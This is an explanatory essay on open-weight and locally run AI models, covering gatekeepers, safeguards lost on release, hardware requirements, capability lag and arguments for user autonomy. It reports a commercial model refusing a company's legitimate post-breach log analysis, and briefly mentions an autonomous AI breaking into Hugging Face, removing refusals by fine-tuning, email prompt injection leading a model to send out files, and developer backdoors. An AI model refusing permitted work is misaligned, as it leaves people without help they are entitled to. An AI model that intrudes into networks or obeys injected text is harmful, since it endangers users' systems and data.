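# Open-weight and local AI models: access, autonomy and safety

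## What does it mean to run an AI model yourself?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run on their own computers and change. Most people know AI through closed models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on machines controlled by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Users send requests to those machines over the internet. Since 2023, and much more since early 2025, developers have also published open-weight models good enough for serious work. A user who downloads one does not need to deal with its developer again.

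People disagree sharply about whether individuals should be able to run AI models themselves. Supporters say people should not need permission to use such a general tool from a few companies, or from the governments that can pressure those companies. Opponents say that requiring permission is one of the few checks on the worst uses, such as making biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, and that an open release permanently removes this check. Both positions depend on what a model is and who holds each part of it.

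### A program and a file of numbers

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers, the weights. To write text, the program cuts the user's request into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic in which the weights are the multipliers. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers call this inference, or running the model.

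The weights start out random. In training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the model's predictions. The file that stores the finished weights contains everything the model has learned to do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the file costs next to nothing, and much of the dispute over open weights comes from that difference.

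Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, on a far smaller set of examples, to change how it behaves. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts, or a university might adapt one to a minority language that the developer ignored. Fine-tuning alters the weights, so anyone who holds them can do it. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, but they decide which training examples to accept and they keep the resulting weights.

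Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. It requires the teacher's outputs but not its weights, so a company can distil a closed model by asking it many questions, until the developer notices and closes the account. Open models can gain some of a closed model's ability this way without anyone publishing or stealing its weights.

### Open-weight and open-source

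CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, classes a model as open based on whether its weights are available. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a stricter definition of open-source AI in 2024. As well as the weights, it requires the code used to process the data, train the model and run it, and enough information about the training data for others to re-create a similar system. It does not require the data itself, because developers cannot legally publish some of it.

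Hardly any well-known release meets that standard. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the data information the definition requires. Some models are fully open, such as Apertus, which a Swiss public consortium released in September 2025 with its weights, data and training code. But the strongest downloadable models are only open-weight.

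The weights are enough to run a model and fine-tune it, but not to find out what data it was trained on or to build its successor. A user who no longer depends on the developer for access to the current model therefore still has to wait for some developer to publish the next one.

Licences can also restrict how people use a model. Meta's licences for its Llama models include restrictions that most definitions of open source rule out. The Chinese company Z.ai published the small *GLM-5.3-Flash* under the MIT licence, a standard licence that permits almost any use, but wrote its own licence for the full-sized GLM-5.3. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), that licence allows local use, fine-tuning and commercial use, and requires a security review only of organisations with over $10 billion in yearly revenue that want to offer the model to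 others as a service. Courts can enforce such terms against companies within their jurisdiction, but the model file still runs for anyone who ignores them.

### Who stands between the user and the model

A gatekeeper is any party that can refuse, watch, change or end someone's use of a model. The number of gatekeepers a user has depends mostly on whose machine the model runs on.

| Where the model runs | Who can refuse a request | Who can read it | Who can change the model | Who can withdraw it |
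|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app or interface | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Third-party host | The host | The host | The host | The host, though other hosts may still offer the model |
| Rented server | Nobody request by request; the cloud company can close the account | The cloud company, if it inspects the machine | The user | The cloud company can end the rental; copies kept elsewhere survive |
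| Own server | The organisation that owns it | That organisation | That organisation | That organisation |
| Own device | Nobody but the user | The user | The user | The user |

A developer that runs its own model holds every power in the table. It may promise by contract not to keep or read what customers send, and many business customers rely on such promises, but it is still able to do both. It can also switch to a different model under the same name from one day to the next. A government that wants to stop people using the model has only one company to approach. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reported that the US government had abruptly withdrawn Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models a month before Kimi K3's launch in July 2026. Customers could not keep running those models because they had no copies of them.

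The vocabulary tends to mislead when a third party hosts the model. A host such as the American company Fireworks loads open-weight models onto its own machines and sells access to them. For the customer, this works much like using a developer's interface. The host can filter requests, log them, quietly substitute a compressed version of the model, or drop it from the catalogue, so the customer still has a gatekeeper. But open weights let the customer switch hosts, because any other company can host the same file. That option is valuable when one host is expensive or restrictive, but much less so if a law binds all the hosts.

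Much "open" AI use takes this form. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks alone processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's programming interface handled at the end of March. Nobody can count what runs on private machines, so the split between hosted and local use is unknown. But these figures make it unsafe to assume that people who choose open-weight models mostly run them at home.

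A user can rent a server in a data centre and install the weights on it. The cloud company does not normally look at individual requests and does not influence how the model behaves, but it owns the hardware and can end the contract. An organisation that buys its own server no longer depends on a cloud company, but its staff do not necessarily gain any independence. A nurse in a hospital that runs its own model, for example, still depends on the hospital for access. Users avoid this dependence on others only when they run the model on a device they personally control, and even then a phone maker that decides which apps may be installed keeps some control.

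Local deployment means running a model on hardware the user controls, which is different from the model having open weights. An open-weight model can also run on someone else's hardware. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, the page for *GLM-5.3* offers the same weights through commercial inference providers, Hugging Face's own chat app, and notebooks on Google's and Kaggle's servers, as well as a download for software on the user's own machine. Phone makers also ship models that run entirely on the handset but whose weights they never publish.

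On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. Boudier (2026) reports in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that the company first tried to analyse the attack with frontier models behind commercial interfaces, without success. He advises other security teams to have a self-hosted open model ready in advance. This advice suits Hugging Face, whose business is distributing open models, but it also draws on the company's own experience.

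### Which safeguards leave with the weights

Developers protect their models against misuse in two ways. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and the weights hold the results of this training along with everything else the model has learned. They also build protections around the model. When someone sends a request to a closed model, one filter may check the request before the model processes it, and another may check the answer. A monitoring system may record both and flag the account so that staff can ban it.

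A developer that releases a model's weights loses the controls it applies through its own service. People who run a downloaded model need no account that the developer could ban, and the developer doesn't see their requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the commercial open-weight developer Z.ai, lists gating access, monitoring use and rolling back a release as controls that the developer gives up. It also lists labelling AI-generated content, because a developer that runs its own model can put a hidden mark on every output, while a local user can skip that step.

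A host can choose to rebuild some of these protections on its own machines. On a private machine, only the refusals trained into the model remain, so a freshly downloaded model may still decline to answer. Because those refusals are stored in the weights, anyone who has the weights can remove them by fine-tuning.

### Why nobody can undo a release

Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot reach the copies, which run without any connection to the developer. Hugging Face or GitHub can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle to casual misusers, but anyone determined can find a copy that somebody stored or uploaded elsewhere. The operator of a closed model can fix a flaw for all users at once, while a developer of open weights can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch.

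Tse and colleagues call releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse the decision. This makes waiting more valuable than it would be for ordinary software, since a developer that publishes too early cannot recall the weights to fix what it missed. Z.ai acted on something like this reasoning when it presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. The German site KIberblick reported in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that the company did so because the model had turned out better at finding security holes than planned. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, after what it described as two additional weeks of safety evaluation, which is a short time to look for problems in a file that will circulate for years.

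Irreversibility is also much of what users want from open weights. A downloaded model cannot disappear in the way Fable and Mythos did, so a hospital can build on it without fear of losing it. The same permanence worries biosecurity officials, and no form of release offers the benefit without the risk. The permanence matters less over time, though. GPT-2, the first model over which people seriously had this argument, is still freely available, and nobody now worries about what it can do.

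### From GPT-2 to GLM-5.3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and withheld the full version, citing the danger of malicious use. It then published progressively larger versions, ending with the full model that November. It did not release the weights of its next model, GPT-3, and for some years the strongest language models were closed.

Meta released Llama in February 2023, at first giving the weights only to researchers who applied, under a non-commercial licence. Within about a week, someone had put them on a file-sharing network, where anyone could download them. Later that year, Meta let companies use Llama 2 commercially, and by 2024 its largest model competed with some closed models.

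The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it performed comparably to o1, OpenAI's model of the same type, on a number of benchmarks. That August, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, which is surely too strong. But they think the models of summer 2026 can do much of the coding and agent work that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

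Those models came mainly from two Chinese companies. Z.ai had already released GLM-5.2 when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot conceded in the announcement that it still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the best closed models of the time. Moonshot had promised to release the weights, but for the first eleven days K3 was available only through the company's own services, so in practice it was a closed model. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, according to 凤凰网科技's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026), along with a technical report and some of its training software. GLM-5.3 followed a month later and tied with K3 as the top open-weight model on a widely used index of general ability. According to Mozilla, closed models held the first four places on that index on 1 September and open ones held the next four.

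In early December 2026, the leading open-weight models are still mostly Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and an American model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. The gap varies by skill. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that GLM-5.3 performed cybersecurity tasks at a level closed models had reached at least half a year earlier.

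## How capable a model can you run on your own hardware?

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but almost nobody owns a computer that can run it. Models that fit on a home computer have roughly a hundredth as many weights and are further behind the best closed models than Kimi K3 is. You can estimate what a particular machine can run with two short calculations, one for memory and one for speed.

### Fitting the weights into memory

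To write at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all of a model's weights in fast memory. On a home computer, that usually means the memory on the graphics card, whose processor (GPU) does the arithmetic. The weights need

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

because a byte has eight bits. Engineers also call the weights parameters, and write "30B" for a model with 30 billion of them. At 4 bits each, 30 billion weights need 15 billion bytes, or 15 GB. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights need 1,400 GB, or 1.4 TB.

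| Number of weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | What can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB | A good home graphics card |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB | A workstation with unusually large memory |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | A server with eight of the largest data-centre GPUs |

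Developers have usually published weights at 16 bits each. Quantisation stores them in fewer bits by rounding each weight to the nearest of a smaller set of values. Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scaling factor for each, which lets the sixteen values cover a different range in each block. The scaling factors also take some space. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, assumes 0.54 bytes per weight for a typical 4-bit file, which makes the 30-billion-weight model about 16 GB.

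Rounding loses information, and rounding to fewer bits loses more. How much this matters depends on the model and on when the rounding happens. Moonshot simulated 4-bit rounding during the later stages of K3's training, according to its announcement of the model, so the weights adapted to it. When a hobbyist rounds a finished 16-bit model to 4 bits, the weights haven't adapted in this way. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the model at 8 bits, a milder compression, and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. But Z.ai seems to serve the 8-bit version to its own customers, so this may not have been much of a test of the compression.

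The conversation also takes up memory, because the model stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed instead of recomputing them for every new token. Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and another 2 GB for the software. On those assumptions, the 30-billion-weight model needs about 25 GB in total. That is slightly too much for Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB, but it fits on the newer RTX 5090, which has 32 GB. Epoch AI estimates that the largest practical model has about 27 billion weights on the older card and 40 billion on the newer one.

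Those limits assume fairly short conversations. Models that reason in writing before they answer can produce 20,000 tokens for one question, and Epoch AI estimates that the stored results would then take about 16 GB, enough to push the 30-billion-parameter model over the 32 GB card's limit. Designers have since worked to reduce this memory use. Most of K3's layers, for example, keep a summary of the conversation that stays the same size however long the conversation gets.

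For K3, the simple formula comes out a little low. AMD (2026), which sells GPUs for running such models, says the published file is about 1.56 TB. The file is larger mainly because Moonshot left some layers at higher precision, as SemiAnalysis notes in its summary of the model's configuration. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, recommends eight Nvidia B300 or eight AMD MI355X GPUs. It warns that K3 barely fits on a single B300 server and needs at least sixteen GPUs of Nvidia's previous generation. In *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, one user reported getting it to work on sixteen H200s, which are older still.

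Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) because large groups of closely connected chips serve many customers more efficiently. An organisation can run a single copy of the model on eight.

### Speed

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read every weight it uses from memory. The reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by a company that hosts the model, describes the same bottleneck on data-centre hardware. For a single user, then, the highest possible speed is

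tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

where memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read each second. A home card that reads 1,000 GB per second can go through 15 GB of weights about 67 times, so it can write at most 67 tokens a second. Real speeds are lower, partly because the processor also has to read the stored conversation.

Sixty-seven tokens a second is much faster than anyone reads, but a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens of working before its answer would still keep the user waiting five minutes.

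Many recent models partly avoid this limit with a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary ("dense") model uses every weight for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. A model that has 35 billion weights but uses only 3 billion per token reads about 1.6 GB for each token, which raises the limit on the same home card to about 600 tokens a second.

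The design does not save memory. The router may pick different experts for the next token, so all of them have to stay in memory, since fetching them from a disk would be far slower. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to perform better than dense models with the same number of active weights, but worse than dense models with the same total.

K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts, or under 2%, for each token, according to Moonshot's announcement. The active share of all its weights is higher, at nearly 4% (104 billion, according to Moonshot's model card), because every token also passes through layers outside the experts. The layer sizes on the card imply that about 49 billion of the active weights are in the chosen experts, at 4 bits, and about 55 billion are in the shared layers. If the shared layers are at 16 bits, which would also explain the file size, K3 reads roughly 135 GB per token, compared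 with 52 GB if all the active weights were at 4 bits.

This makes it possible to judge schemes for running K3 cheaply. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a post on Hugging Face, proposes a second-hand server with a large amount of ordinary memory and a graphics card. Its author had not built the server but predicted 3 to 6 tokens a second from a bandwidth of 300 to 340 GB per second. Ordinary memory alone would give only about 2.5, so the prediction depends on the graphics card handling a good part of the shared layers. Even at 5 tokens a second, 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than an hour. That might be acceptable for an occasional question, but it is too slow for the coding and agent work that people mostly want K3 for.

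K3 runs much faster on data-centre hardware. In vLLM's tests on sixteen of Nvidia's GB300 chips, it generated 118 tokens a second for one user, and 370 with speculative decoding. In this technique, a small model guesses the next several tokens and K3 checks them all in a single pass, so one reading of the weights can yield several tokens. K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass in coding and 2.6 in creative writing, where the next word is harder to guess.

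### How far open models trail

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates for the best open models in 2026 mostly fall between three and eight months, and much of the disagreement comes from how testers measure the lag.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights, ran the model on rented servers, and compared its results with those of earlier models on tests of software engineering, cybersecurity, science and mathematics. It combined the tests using item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which models solved which tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In April, CAISI had estimated a lag of about eight months for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

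Results on individual tests vary widely around the average. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Public tests make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, partly because the best models already answer nearly all the questions correctly, and partly because developers can tune their models to tests they can see.

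Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI found a shorter lag, averaging four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, they took the best open model and found the latest date when the leading model of the time was not significantly better. This rule is generous because an open model can count as caught up while its estimated score is still lower. When they required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months, the same as CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap had widened slightly.

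They also think their method probably understates the gap, since open models do worse on private tests and closed developers do not release all their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, by the team behind the benchmark WeirdML, compared public and private tests and concluded that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that the gap can be overstated, because testers often run open models through third-party hosts to keep their questions private, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

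Later releases have narrowed the gap again, at least on public measures. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched on 23 October 2026, scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of many benchmarks, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called this the first time a model due for open release had scored so highly against the frontier. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. In December, Raschka calculated a 93-day lag for the model, which is in line with Epoch AI's long-run average. If private tests double the gap, the true lag would be closer to six months.

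### What fits on a home card

Hardly any of these models can run at home, so their lag is a poor guide to what an individual can run. In 2025, Epoch AI measured the lag separately for models that fit on a single gaming graphics card. It drew one trend line through the best small open models and another through the best models of any kind, then averaged the gap between them. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, a little over seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

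I would trust the longest of these most, if the question is what using the models is like.

Epoch AI itself warns that developers of small models have a strong incentive to tune them to well-known tests. Votes on open-ended conversations are harder to tune for, but small models were catching up on that measure, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

Those figures describe models from summer 2025. Epoch AI's 2026 data include a newer one, Qwen 3.5 Flash, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 35 billion weights and uses 3 billion of them per token. A model of that size fits on a 32 GB card. In February 2026 it scored about 145 on Epoch AI's combined capability index, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed by April 2025, which suggests a lag of around ten months. This estimate is rough because the score's margin of error runs from 141 to 151, and because Epoch AI tested the version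 Alibaba hosts, which may differ from a downloadable one.

Kimi K2.5, then one of the strongest open models and far too large for any home computer, scored 148 on the same index, while Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 157. On this measure, a home user lost less by choosing a small open model over a huge one than by choosing an open model over a closed one. Private tests might well show a bigger gap between the two open models, since long tasks tend to expose the weaknesses of small models.

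### What a very large model costs to run

Epoch AI put the price of an RTX 5090 at under $2,500 in 2025, excluding the rest of the computer. According to the recycled-hardware post, people usually expect to need a GPU cluster costing over $100,000 to run a model like K3. Some supporters of open models see this price gap as a safeguard, since a dangerous model poses less risk if few people can afford to run it.

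Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and favours open releases, made this argument in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with unusual hacking ability. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he guessed from its price that Mythos had about 8 trillion weights. He estimated that running a model that size would take on the order of 100 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day, and that it might still be very slow. Far fewer people can get that hardware than can download a file, so he concluded that an open model like Mythos would help the best attackers but not every teenager.

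Lambert warned readers not to treat his numbers as ground truth, and Anthropic has not published the model's size. His numbers are at least consistent with each other, since eight trillion weights at 8 bits need 8 TB, which is the combined memory of a hundred 80 GB H100s. At 4 bits, about half as many chips would hold the weights.

Price is a weaker barrier than it first appears, because users can rent the chips instead of buying them. Lambert's $10,000 figure is a daily running cost, which a company, a government or a successful criminal group could pay for a week without much trouble. Renting is also quick. Hyperstack, a cloud company with an interest in making this look easy, had K3 answering requests on 28 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released the weights and eleven minutes after starting the software. But renters need an account and a means of payment, so the cloud company could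 in principle identify someone who misuses the model.

Lambert's figures work out at about $100 per chip per day. At that rate, sixteen chips for K3 would cost $1,600 a day, and newer chips would probably cost more. A single user who drew 118 tokens a second around the clock would get about 10 million tokens a day, which Moonshot sold at launch for about $150, plus a charge for input. Hosts can charge less because their chips produce tokens for many customers each time they read the weights. An individual who rents a private copy of K3 therefore pays perhaps ten times as much for the same text. A private copy avoids the host's logs and filters, which could be worth the extra money to a hospital or an attacker.

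The barrier also weakens over time, because smaller models keep matching the abilities of older, larger ones. If the lag of six to twelve months for home cards holds, a gaming computer could run a model with something close to the general ability of today's best closed models by late 2027. This estimate is extrapolated from benchmark averages, and a particular dangerous skill could arrive sooner or later. Lambert expected the best open models to fall further behind in general ability, but that had not happened on the public indexes by December 2026. His argument is sound about who could run a Mythos-sized model in the month of its release, but it is much less reassuring about who could run models of similar ability over the following year.

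### Which models the two sides are arguing about

People arguing about open weights often ignore this difference in size. Supporters tend to describe a person with a private assistant whose conversations no company can read, and which no company can alter or switch off. An individual can get this from a small model on a personal device, but the few who can run K3 on their own machines are mostly organisations.

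Opponents of open-weight releases mostly worry about the largest models, because the uses they fear require expert knowledge or long stretches of independent work, where small models are weakest. So someone could support strict limits on releasing the next K3 and no limits on a 30-billion-weight model that runs on a laptop. For now, such a policy would preserve most of the personal autonomy at stake while addressing most of the concern about catastrophe.

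The two groups of models are connected, however. Alongside R1, DeepSeek published small models it had made by distilling R1 into Alibaba's Qwen models. One of these, with 32 billion weights, was among the best models that a home graphics card could run at the time. Limits on large open releases could therefore slow progress in small models, although a company can also distil a large model it keeps closed. A limit based on size alone would also become less effective every year, as small models gained the abilities that had justified restricting the large ones.

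## What is the argument for AI without gatekeepers?

Supporters of open weights rarely set out their case as a single argument, and they disagree about which part of it matters most. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI is becoming a general means of thinking, working and speaking.
2. Whoever controls access to such a means has power over the people who depend on it.
3. Those who hold this power will abuse it, misjudge how to use it, or gather more and more of it.
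4. People who run a model themselves escape that power.
5. So people should be free to run models themselves, unless someone shows a strong reason to stop them.

The first four lines are claims about how the world works, and the last is about what people should be free to do. The last line also depends on a value judgement: living under such power is bad enough that anyone who wants to stop people from escaping it must justify doing so. Most people would accept something like this, but for different reasons, and their reasons affect how much the argument can justify. For example, having five rival providers might satisfy someone who cares about competition, but it wouldn't help someone who cares about privacy if all five keep logs.

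### How an assistant gives its provider power

The first premise is partly a forecast. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expected AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, to take over most of what people now do online, though they conceded that agents might prove too unreliable or too expensive. That doubt has since weakened. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, describes a shift from chatbots to agents that use hundreds of tools on a single task.

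An agent that shops, searches and writes for someone is an intermediary between that person and everybody else. Kapoor and colleagues classify intermediaries by whether they represent one side or go between the two, whose interests they serve, and how far they determine what each side can do. A lawyer, for example, should represent the client, while Amazon goes between buyers and sellers, takes a cut, and shapes which products buyers see. Kapoor and colleagues expect companies to build "platform agents" that follow Amazon's model by default. A platform agent could steer purchases towards advertisers, and after years of conversations it would hold so much information about its user that switching to another agent would be painful. Kapoor and colleagues instead want people to have "agent advocates", which act only for the user and run on the user's hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

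They also point out that a company can enforce any other rule it likes with the same techniques it uses to stop a model from helping criminals. Determined attackers can often get round these techniques, but ordinary users mostly can't, so the techniques most reliably constrain the people who pose the least danger.

A provider's power depends on its customers' alternatives. A customer who can switch to an equally good rival in five minutes does not depend much on either company. The second premise is therefore stronger for agents that hold years of a person's records than for a chatbot that answers occasional questions. It is stronger still if rivals copy one another's rules or a government imposes the same rules on all of them.

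### Why advocates expect the power to go wrong

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, made the best-known version of the argument about concentration. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards for developing the most capable models. Many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google. "Dislightenment" is Howard's word for reversing the gains of the Enlightenment.

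Howard argues that nobody can build a general-purpose tool, such as a pen or a computer, that is impossible to misuse. A regulator who insists that the model itself be safe must therefore keep it from the public and allow only a narrow service based on it. People inside the company still have the full model, which they can fine-tune, study and use to build its successor. If AI becomes very powerful, nobody outside can compete without the same access. Some will spend the roughly $100 million that Howard thought a model cost in 2023, and others will turn to bribery, blackmail or theft. Only the rich and the unscrupulous will then have full use of the technology, and Howard fears that such a large imbalance could lead to the subjugation of whole societies.

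The argument about incentives is convincing. But an open release gives a model to everyone, including people who could never have stolen or trained one, while a theft gives it to only a few more groups. The risk of theft is therefore not enough reason to release a model openly. Howard's argument also depends on his claim that most people mean well and, given the same models, will defend society better than a few companies could. That could be true of computer security but false of biology, where a single successful attack might be catastrophic.

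Howard also argues that limits on AI could work only with surveillance of everyone's computers, because gamers could pool their graphics cards to train a model. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects this kind of objection in defending a plan for the United States and China to keep track of all AI chips. For the largest models, Howard's claim looks exaggerated. Kimi K3 needs a data-centre server, and a government could keep a register of those without looking inside anyone's laptop. The claim becomes more plausible as smaller machines gain the same abilities.

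People with power can also do harm through bad judgement. The AI researcher Andrew Ng gives an example in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the company first tried to analyse the logs with a commercial model, which refused on safety grounds. Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 instead. The commercial model's provider meant no harm, but its general rule was wrong for this customer at the time the customer most needed help.

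*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) draws the general lesson from history that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Howard went further in a June 2026 thread, quoted by Willison, arguing that anyone who wants to slow AI's self-improvement should bar the leading lab from using its best model for AI research and let everyone else have it. Howard himself would prefer to open up that research to as many people as possible.

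### Privacy and free inquiry

People tell an AI assistant things they would otherwise tell a doctor or write in a diary. They may stop asking about an illness, a religious doubt or an unpopular political idea if they think somebody could read the question. Buterin fears that people will get used to "feeding your entire life to cloud-based AI" just when encrypted messaging has become normal.

Each person's interest in thinking unobserved supports an individual right to use AI without gatekeepers. That interest does not depend on making the economy more productive, and it remains even if a government shows that most users are happy with the current services.

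It is less clear that the right requires open weights. Buterin lists six dangers, and running the model locally removes only one of them, the remote company's access to his data. His web searches still reveal his interests. A malicious email could hijack the model and make it send out his files, or the model could send them by mistake. Its developer might have hidden a backdoor in it, and the other software on the machine has flaws. He therefore confines the model to folders he has chosen and must approve by hand any message it sends to anyone else.

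Local models also fail at some of the work Buterin cares about. A 35-billion-weight model on his laptop wrote a working game of Snake at the first attempt, but it could not write an unfamiliar piece of cryptography, and he eventually gave that job to Claude. For such cases he wants ways to use a remote model without giving up his privacy. One is a payment method that stops the server from linking two requests to the same person. Another is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that is supposed to keep even the machine's operator from seeing the data inside. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes a prototype that protects a conversation from the user's computer to the cloud processor. Buterin warns that people break this hardware "all the time". If it became dependable, the privacy argument would support sealed cloud services about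 as well as it supports downloadable models.

Free inquiry requires more than privacy, because a provider that cannot read a user's questions can still train its model to refuse some of them.

### Freedom from a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a different reason to object to gatekeepers. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, he argues that one person dominates another if they can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if they never do. His standard example is a slave whose master happens to be kind and never interferes. The slave still lives by the master's permission and has to stay in favour. Pettit thinks political freedom consists of non-domination, the absence of such a relationship.

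Under this theory, an AI provider's good record is irrelevant, because its customers still depend on its goodwill and on that of any government that can give it orders, as Claude Fable's users found in 2026. Kapoor and colleagues reason similarly when they write that people who can deal with each other only through a self-interested go-between are subject to its "arbitrary power". The non-domination argument therefore does not need the third premise, that the holders of power will misuse it.

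But non-domination does not always require independence. Pettit describes two remedies: giving the weaker side resources of its own, and making the stronger side answer to law. Tenants do not all need to own houses if the law stops landlords from evicting them on a whim. A law could likewise require AI providers to give notice, reasons and a right of appeal before they close an account. Kapoor and colleagues consider legal remedies including privacy law, antitrust and rules for platforms, but doubt that the United States will adopt strong federal ones. People can use a downloaded model without waiting for such laws. Having one also helps when the government itself wants someone's access cut off, since legal protection is least dependable then.

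So individuals have this claim too, but it is a claim to protection from arbitrary power, and running their own models is only one way to get that protection.

### The letter of July 2026

The advocates' most prominent statement, Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), hardly mentions individual rights. The letter is dated 24 July 2026. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 company signatories by 2 August, and the number later passed 270. The signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia, as well as OpenAI, which joined late. Anthropic did not sign and published its own position three days later.

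Many signatories would profit from what the letter recommends. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers, and hosts such as Fireworks and Together AI sell access to the models.

The letter argues that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own, create competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers, and keep customers from being locked in to one supplier. It asks policymakers to provide more computing power for startups and researchers, to support shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It also defends distillation as a normal way to improve models, and suggests targeted legal remedies for unlawful extraction from closed ones.

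These reasons support a policy that is useful at present, but the competition argument would weaken if closed models became cheap and plentiful, or if two companies came to dominate the open ones. Sovereignty, meaning an organisation's or a country's control over the technology it relies on, can even count against a particular open model, because a model that makes a company more independent of its suppliers may make its country more dependent on another. According to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, AT&T uses open models, some of them Chinese, partly to gain control over its data. The same think tank reports that the US government is considering restrictions because it does not want American companies to rely on Chinese models.

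The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It answers that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Both replies are reasonable, but the letter does not mention biological weapons, where a defender with an equally good model may not be able to stop an attack in time. It also asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but by the time anyone demonstrates a serious harm from an open model, people will already have copied the weights. The American Action Forum, which is sympathetic to open models, thinks the letter does not fully address the concerns.

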